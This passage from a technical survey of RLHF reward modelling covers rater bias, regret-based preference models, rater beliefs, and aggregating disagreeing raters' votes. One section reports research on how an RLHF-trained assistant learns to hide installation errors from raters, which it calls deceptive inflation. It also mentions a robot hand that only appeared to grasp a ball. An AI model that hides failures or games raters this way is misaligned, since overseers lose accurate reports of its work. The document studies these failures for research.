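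Hong and colleagues extend their result to wrong discount factors. The extension is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, despite seeming to contradict it, because a unique best-fitting reward rules out the undetectable shaping that causes the large errors. The extension is weak in practice. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it guarantees only that the KL divergence is at most 400.

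Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely determine a unique reward, and that nobody has established when strong concavity holds. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between weights, since two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close by that measure but lead to opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which their own concavity assumption fails.

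Their experiments support the optimistic view for simple tasks. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then inferred the pad's position from it using increasingly accurate models of the players. The error fell as the models improved. But the reward had only one unknown number, so the task had little of the ambiguity behind the pessimistic theorems.

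Asking raters to compare finished responses avoids some of these dangers. The Bradley–Terry model has no discount factor, and raters who judge only the responses in front of them don't have to predict an action's consequences. Systematic bias is still dangerous, because even a moderate bias can reverse the ranking of two responses.

### Letting κ vary

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each vote its own $\kappa$. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that bias influenced the vote, and the reward model's loss uses

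$$\kappa = \sigma\big(k\,(t - D)\big)$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\kappa$ falls around it. With $t = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a vote with $D = 0.1$ gets a $\kappa$ of 0.98 and a vote with $D = 0.9$ gets 0.018. The second vote then has almost no effect on the fitted reward.

The estimate depends on which response the rater chose, so a correct answer keeps its full weight even when the question misleads most people. Suppose 75 raters choose a biased answer and 25 choose the correct one. The fitted reward of the correct answer is 1.1 lower than that of the biased answer if $\kappa = 1$ for every rater, but 3.6 higher with the two values of $\kappa$ above.

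They tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases, such as the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. On the larger of two datasets, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training. The results after training on labels that favoured the biased answer to varying degrees were as follows.

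| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers, κ fixed at 1 | Unbiased answers, κ varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each unbiased one, other fixed values of $\kappa$ did about as badly as $\kappa = 1$. We would expect this, because changing $\kappa$ to the same new value for every vote only rescales the fitted rewards.

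The method works largely by replacing the raters' judgement with the language model's. In the example with 100 raters, the reward model agreed with the 25 because the language model had given the other 75 lower scores. For 21 types of bias, the language model identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, and the method raised performance by more than 80 percentage points on each. For the four types where the language model's accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 percentage point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the language model was consistently wrong. These labels supply a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

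The researchers simulated the biased labels and treated one answer to each question as correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method handles real raters' opinions about style or tone, where it is less clear what counts as a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a model decides which expressed preferences to discount.

### Learning only the order

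Another approach is to assume less about raters' errors. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks any two responses in the same order as the true reward. They assume raters pick the better response with probability $\xi(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the reward gap and $\xi$ is any increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases.

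With enough votes on a pair, the majority vote gives the right order whatever the shape of $\xi$. Real datasets have few votes per pair, so Sun and colleagues prove a bound for a model that learns to predict votes across many pairs. Its conditions are so strict that even if the model matches 99.5% of votes and raters are right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly every pair, the bound guarantees the correct order for at most 70% of pairs. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, each was right about 84% of the time, and no model could match more than about 84% of their new votes.

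To learn the order, Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response won or lost its comparison, without showing it the other response. They use the classifier's log-odds of winning as the reward. In experiments with six language models, an existing reward model supplied the labels in place of raters. The classifiers performed better than Bradley–Terry models when many labels were wrong, but worse when fewer than 10% were.

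The simulated raters in these experiments followed the logistic curve with a single $\kappa$, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the results don't show that the classifier is more robust to raters who deviate from that model. Its advantage must have come from something else, such as being easier to fit to noisy data.

Sun and colleagues also suggest making votes more accurate by comparing responses to different prompts, since their rewards usually differ more. If rewards for one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raters with $\kappa = 1$ pick the better of two random responses only 67% of the time. With a standard deviation of about 3.2, the figure is 84%. Comparing across prompts produced better reward models in the experiments, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. But the simulated rater scored every response on one scale,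 so the experiments don't show whether people can do this.

Order consistency also doesn't help with systematic bias. In the length example, raters chose the worse answer 62% of the time, which violates the requirement that $\xi$ is at least 0.5. Knowing the order of the responses is enough only for some uses of a reward model. Sun and colleagues tested their reward model by picking the best of 500 responses to each prompt, which depends only on the order. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps, so it still needs a model of raters' errors.

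## What do raters compare when they judge two behaviours?

A rater who watches a short clip of a robot might be judging the reward it earns during the clip, the quality of its decisions, or where those decisions will probably lead. Even if raters make no errors that a developer needs to correct, the same votes imply different rewards depending on which of these the developer assumes.

### Reward earned or reward missed

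The usual assumption is that raters compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip, or segment. Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. In one segment it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose each equally often, though almost anyone would prefer the first.

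Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters compare regret, which is how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the Q-function introduced earlier, here without KL penalties, and $V^*(s)$ its highest value in state $s$. For a segment $\tau$,

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

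If every action has a predictable effect, the intermediate values cancel. Regret is then the value at the start, minus the reward earned, minus the value at the end.

| Segment | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The regret model predicts that 98% of votes go to the first segment.

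The two models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 100. Buying it and winning has a partial return of 99, compared with 0 for not buying. The regret is 0.9 whether the ticket wins or loses, because the decision to buy loses 0.9 on average.

Votes based on partial return can also leave the goal undetermined. If the two segments in every pair have the same length, adding 2 to every step's reward changes no votes. But the van now earns 1 per step, so its best policy is to never arrive. (The more favourable result by Skalse and colleagues allowed comparisons between a step and doing nothing.) Under the regret model, the same addition changes which actions are optimal and so changes the votes. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based votes determine the set of optimal policies, even if raters never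 make errors.

### What people did in a delivery game

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants to drive a van around a 10-by-10 grid, with costs and rewards given in dollars. The participants then compared pairs of short segments. Removing people who misunderstood the task left 1,812 judgements from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more.

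The average loss per judgement was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the choices people actually made. Regret fits better than partial return, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

The difference mattered more when the researchers inferred rewards from the votes. With fewer than about 100 votes, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced it. The researchers had collected some of the segment pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them. They had also made optimal routes hard to spot, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage. The evidence for the regret model is therefore fairly strong, but it comes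 from only one game, and the participants already knew the rewards.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most developers still assume that raters compare partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what those developers learn if raters in fact judge by regret. The negative of an action's regret is its advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. Regret-based votes depend on sums of advantages exactly as votes in the standard model depend on sums of rewards, so the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the advantage.

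In the van example, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, while the true reward for each is −1. Training on these advantages still gives the right policy, because the best actions in each state have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage. A policy can therefore total at most 0, and it reaches 0 only if it always chooses a best action. The advantage is also the true reward shaped with the potential $V^*$, so each step's reward reflects its long-term consequences. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from fitted advantages than from the true reward.

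Treating fitted advantages as rewards can fail when they are all wrong by the same constant, an error that comparisons of equal-length segments cannot detect. If every value is 1.5 too high, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5. The van can then gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it never arrives. In tasks where the agent should keep going, an error in the other direction can make it stop. In only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs did treating the advantage as a reward perform differently from choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the total reward around the best available loop predicted which method did better.

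Including segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for each extra step, makes this error smaller but doesn't remove it. Like other shaped rewards, the advantages can also fail in a new environment, for example by still favouring the old route after a road closes.

### Training a policy directly from regret

If votes reveal advantages, a developer can skip the reward altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, did this with the maximum-entropy objective, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour with weight $\alpha$. Under that objective, $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, a relation closely related to the reading of a language model's logits as a Q-function. Putting it into the regret model, and leaving out discounting, gives the loss

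$$-\sum_{(\tau_w,\,\tau_l)} \log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{t \in \tau_w} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{t \in \tau_l} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

where $\tau_w$ is the preferred segment and $\tau_l$ the other. At $\alpha = 1$, a policy that steps towards the destination 88% of the time and away from it 12% of the time predicts that the better two-step segment wins 98% of votes.

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) needs no reward model, value estimates or reinforcement learning. It recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited votes that follow the regret model. CPL becomes DPO if each segment is a single action, both segments start from the same state, and a reference policy is added. Like DPO, CPL has little control over actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the losing segment less weight in the loss.

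On six simulated robot-arm tasks, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) usually beat a method that fitted a reward and then applied offline reinforcement learning, and it trained 1.6 times as fast. A program generated the votes for these tasks using the regret model, which CPL assumes raters follow. With a few hundred human votes, CPL scored 109 against 89 on one simulated walking dataset but 48 against 72 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the second dataset followed preset rules instead of judging by regret.

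The regret model is now well established. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) lists it and partial return as the two mainstream models.

### Does the distinction matter for text?

For two responses to the same prompt, it doesn't matter whether raters compare reward or regret, because the responses differ by the same amount in both. The starting value cancels because the prompt is the same, and no future value remains because both responses end the task. Comparing whole trajectories can remove the distinction in other tasks too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in its simulations because partial-return votes on segments don't match human judgements, though whole trajectories make it harder to tell which steps deserve credit.

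In a conversation, raters who judge by immediate reward can prefer a different reply from raters who judge by regret. Suppose a user asks a vague question. Reply X asks what they mean, which is worth 0 now but leads to an answer worth 3. Reply Y guesses, which is worth 1 now and leads to another 1 later. Raters who judge only the immediate reward choose Y 73% of the time, while those who judge by regret choose X just as often.

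Developers have usually trained chatbots to maximise the fitted score of each reply, as if the conversation ended there. If raters judge by immediate reward, this training wrongly favours Y. If they judge by regret, the score includes the later consequences and the policy correctly learns X. Knox and colleagues argue that the regret model therefore makes better sense of existing practice, which is a reason to hope that raters judge conversations by regret but not evidence that they do.

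### What raters believe

Judging by regret requires raters to know what would happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure on the right side of a grid. A rater who wrongly believes the robot can exit on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, may prefer a segment that moves left. A developer who assumes raters' beliefs are correct will then infer a large reward at the left edge.

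Marklund and Van Roy's alternative scores a segment by its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $V$ is the rater's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The developer fits $r$ and $V$ together, which can separate the rater's goals from their beliefs because two segments that end in the same state have the same $V$, so the rater's choice between them depends only on rewards. Marklund and Van Roy proved that the fitted $r$ captures the rater's goals if the rater prefers whichever segment has the better imagined future, and if the segment's effects on that future eventually fade.

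Raters may also misjudge how capable the agent is. For example, a rater who overestimates an agent's driving may prefer a short road along a cliff when the agent would be safer on the longer road inland. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) therefore replaces the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow after training. *SP3O* (2026) similarly assumes that raters extrapolate from the policy they are watching.

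Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car gets through and −10 if it falls, and the inland road is worth 0. A rater who expects the car to get through 90% of the time values the cliff road at 8, and so prefers it. If the trained car gets through only 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −2, and training on the rater's preference makes the policy worse.

However, labels based on accurate beliefs about an agent do not always lead to the best results. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents that sometimes moved at random. When the agents moved at random 50% of the time, labels that allowed for the random moves led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels that assumed perfect control. When the agents moved at random only 10% of the time, labels that assumed perfect control worked better, with a return of 3.1 against 1.5.

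An experiment tested whether beliefs affect real votes. One group of people watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. All the drives were legal. The analysis covered 46 people per group.

People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. If we pick one person from each group and ignore ties, then about 65% of the time the person who saw the crashes is the more cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

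The result shows that what raters see beforehand can change their votes. It is weaker evidence that raters' beliefs about the car caused the change, since a crash video might also make people more safety-conscious in general. Participants who had seen the crashes described the car's skills less favourably in their written comments, which gives some support to the belief explanation.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the current policy's behaviour before they vote. They warn that a developer who selected only flattering examples would be manipulating the votes.

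### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can be wrong about the past as well as the future. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only an observation, such as a log file, and judge it by the average return they think lies behind it. Standard RLHF then trains the policy to look good to the rater. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average return as raters judge it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate its returns, counting underestimates as zero, and let $E^-$ be the average underestimate, defined the same way. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to another policy:

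- Deceptive inflation: $E^+$ is higher and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher. The policy looks better partly because raters overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: $E^-$ is lower and $J$ is lower. The policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

They proved that if a given course of events always produces the same observation, and RLHF's optimal policy is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. By definition, $J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$. RLHF's policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly optimal one, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. This requires a higher $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^-$, which is overjustification. The same holds for DPO.

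One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3 and not trying 0. When the log shows nothing, the rater assigns some probability to a hidden failure and the rest to the assistant not having tried. The table gives average returns when the rater is trusting and the installation works half the time, and when the rater is suspicious and the installation rarely works.

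| Action | True return (50% success) | As judged (20% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | As judged (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.7 | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.7 |

RLHF trains the assistant to hide its errors from the trusting rater, which is called deceptive inflation. With the suspicious rater, the problem is overjustification. Silence looks bad to this rater, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, even though it should not try.

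A developer who knew how raters interpret each log could fit the reward to what the raters believed had happened. This is guaranteed to work only if the votes, interpreted this way, determine every return up to a shared constant. They don't in the installation example, because a success with error messages suppressed leaves the same log as an ordinary success, so the votes determine only an average of the two rewards. A reward function could fit every vote while being far too high for the suppressed success and correspondingly too low for the ordinary one, and it could then teach the assistant to hide errors.

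Lang and colleagues modelled the rater's beliefs in four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong action. This led to the best action in three cases, though they attributed one of these to luck because the rater's votes were not enough to determine the returns. When the votes are enough, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

Nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible course of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes those beliefs by a set of features. In an early experiment, raters watching video sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knows that these raters believed the ball was in the hand can treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping. Lang and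 Forré proved that the ambiguity about what raters value disappears if the combinations of features they believe they see are varied enough to span all those that can occur. They suggest using a large pretrained model to represent raters' beliefs, but have not tested this.

Showing raters everything that has happened so far would not help if the harm comes later. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who mispredict what will happen after they act on an AI system's answer.

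### Changing the raters instead of the model

A developer can also try to make raters judge the way the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught every rater the rewards so they could check which preference model fitted the votes.

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
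|---|---|---|---|
| Show each segment's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them, then use a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes | Not significantly |

Showing raters the numbers is impossible in practice because it requires the true reward. Training worked within one game, but people trained to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating when they moved to a new game. Untrained people's judgements were already closer to the regret model than trained people's were to partial return, which left less room for improvement.

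The questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by where the van ended up, but it significantly moved their votes towards regret. The results of the smaller experiments are probably less certain than reported, because the tests compare individual votes and each person cast about 50.

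Rewards inferred from the influenced votes usually led to better driving. The clearest exception was training people to use partial return in the same game, which made the results worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial-return model's difficulty in identifying rewards, which raters can't fix by following the model more closely.

They suggest that developers could deliberately ask both kinds of question. Votes based on partial return would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and votes based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

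## What does one reward function mean when raters disagree?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a single person's reward explains all the choices in the data. Preference datasets pool choices from many people, and developers fit one reward function to the whole pool. If those people want different things, the fitted function may not match any one person's preferences, and the response it ranks highest depends on how the fitting method combines their choices.

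### What agreement rates measure

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used each rater's individual judgements to measure disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Among pairs where at least one rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic unrelated to the coefficient $\kappa$, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

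Agreement rates mix random error, ambiguous questions and real differences in what people want. The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors could mean that each picked the better response about 84% of the time. It could equally mean that nobody made mistakes, but 84% of the contractors preferred one response and 16% preferred the other.

To find out why raters disagreed, three of the researchers read 50 pairs with split ratings from each dataset. They attributed the disagreement at least partly to response length in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, to an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and to errors in a response in 14% and 24%. One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server and the other acted as one, and both are reasonable readings of the prompt.

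Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differing tastes rather than mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the text, so they can't show that a rater who chose the longer response would choose it again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that individual raters were often inconsistent. In the PRISM dataset, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Some of those differences may be justified, since similar prompts aren't identical, but random error probably accounts for more of the disagreement than Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests.

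Reward models don't reflect these divisions well. Developers often replace the votes on a pair with the majority's choice before training, which hides any split. But even when Zhang and colleagues trained models on every individual vote, the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large when raters were divided as when they agreed.

### A majority favourite that comes second

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and each pair gets the same number of votes.

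| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A beats each of the others by majority vote, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy would return B about 95% of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same rankings in an example about five people's favourite colours.

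Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the data cover all pairs evenly and the reward function can take any form, the fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This happens because maximum likelihood makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the order of the rewards must match the order of the average win rates.

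Their theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the votes but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or the instructions a rater received. The restriction to flexible reward functions matters because rewards that are linear in fixed features can't implement the Borda count, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes.

B's victory depends on C, although C is nobody's first choice. A would come first if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs, or if the developer replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Each of these seemingly technical decisions about data collection changes the voting rule.

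*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists other weaknesses of the Borda count that carry over to RLHF. Adding near-copies of a response can change the winner, and raters can gain by voting insincerely. In the example, if slightly more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would win.

### Can votes reveal what is best on average?

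B may still be the better choice. Suppose A's supporters value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the other raters value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A. But if A's supporters value B at only 0.1, and the others value C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, the averages are 0.46 for B and 0.92 for A. Both cases produce the same votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

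Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US federal aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 20. Including it raises utility by 3.2 per user on average, but only 20% of users vote for it, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

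The Borda count ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This condition is plausible when the departures are random misjudgements, but much less so in the Pell Grant example, where one option matters enormously to a minority and the others don't.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose there are three equal groups of raters, and the first ranks three responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century.

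No reward function can fit these votes. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the reward gaps around a circle must add up to zero, but each two-thirds majority requires a gap of $\log 2$, for a total of about 2.08. Every response has an average win rate of 0.5, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, and a developer who looked only at the fitted rewards would conclude that nobody had a preference.

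If the data leave out one pair, the fit looks decisive instead. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers a dataset with no comparisons of A with C. The fit puts A first and C last, and it predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, when A would actually win 33% of the time.

### Modelling the spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each response a distribution of rewards in place of a single number. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the model predicts votes by

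$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cautious developer can then maximise a low percentile of the reward. A divisive response with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 has a higher average than a bland one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. But its 1st percentile is −3.2, compared with −0.2 for the bland response.

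They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which criterion the raters had used for each pair. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

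| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of rewards, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of rewards, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The spread model in the table uses a fixed list of possible rewards instead of a normal distribution. The improvement came from caution about responses with a wide spread; modelling the spread didn't help by itself. The disagreement here was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles people with different values. Zhang and colleagues also found that reward distributions were better than single scores at identifying pairs that divide raters.

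The method can't distinguish a wide spread caused by differing values from one caused by raters' random errors. The formula also treats the two rewards as independent draws, although the same person judges both responses.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, abandon the reward function altogether. They train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. This model can represent cycles. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

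$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. An opponent can always copy $\pi$ and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.5. The minimax theorem implies that some policy does guarantee 0.5, so no other policy beats it on average. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

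In the 60–40 example, the equilibrium always returns A. With three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle, it returns each response a third of the time. If those groups instead make up 40%, 35% and 25% of people, Pásztor and colleagues' formula for such cycles gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A Bradley–Terry fit would rank B first, although 65% of people prefer A to B.

In practice, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player. The equilibrium then satisfies

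$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi \mid x)/\beta}$$

This is the usual formula for the optimal policy, with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself.

IPO has almost the same solution, except that it measures the win rate against the responses in a fixed dataset. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied an online version, which draws both responses in each pair from the current policy and has a preference model label them. The comparison responses now change with the policy, so training can settle only at the Nash equilibrium, the policy that is optimal against itself. They also proved that online IPO has the same average update as self-play, in which a policy learns by competing against a copy of itself. Online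 DPO generally has different solutions, and the ordinary RLHF policy is one of them if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains a policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. They proved that after $T$ steps, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At $\beta = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 would take about 80,000 steps, and the proof assumes that each step is exact.

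On a summarisation task, a PaLM 2 model preferred the best version of Nash-MD to RLHF 60% of the time, and plain self-play to RLHF 49% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair test, because the two approaches rely on different learned models. Pásztor and colleagues found a similar win rate of 61% with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their judge was a preference model fitted to the dataset that supplied the training prompts, so the result doesn't show that people would agree.

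Nash learning gives up some useful properties of a reward. When no response is a majority favourite, the policy has to randomise among responses, which is a problem when users need consistent answers. Training is harder because the opponent keeps changing. The preference model also has to represent the population's preferences accurately for every pair of responses, which Pásztor and colleagues consider difficult for open-ended tasks.

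Nash learning doesn't protect minorities either. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that it still optimises an average, so it can't distinguish a response that some people love and others hate from one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. In the 60–40 example, it always returns A, the last choice of 40% of raters, although B is everyone's first or second choice. Some people would consider B fairer.

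If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that returned A 60% of the time and B 40% would match people's first choices, but Nash learning isn't designed to produce that policy. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that exactly matching a population's preferences is impossible in a broad class of Nash learning games, even if the developer applies a smooth transformation to the preference probabilities.

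### Do cycles happen in practice?

A method designed for cycles may be unnecessary if real preferences rarely contain them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real rankings aren't random, because people mostly agree that a correct answer is better than a wrong one, and such agreement makes cycles less likely. Even with random rankings and many raters, the chance of a cycle among three responses is only about 9%.

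The causes of disagreement also give some reason to expect few cycles. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majorities can't form a cycle if the options lie along one line and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal point. Preferences about length probably have roughly this form, and length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. Black's theorem doesn't apply when people disagree about length, format and tone at once.

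Direct evidence of cycles is limited. Pásztor and colleagues cite reports of them in human feedback and AI judges' labels. Dong and colleagues fitted rewards to preferences about jokes, types of sushi and chatbot responses, and found that the part of the error due to inconsistent preferences grew as the model distinguished more finely between items. That part also rises when votes contain no cycles but don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, as in the 60–40 example, so it can't be used to count cycles.

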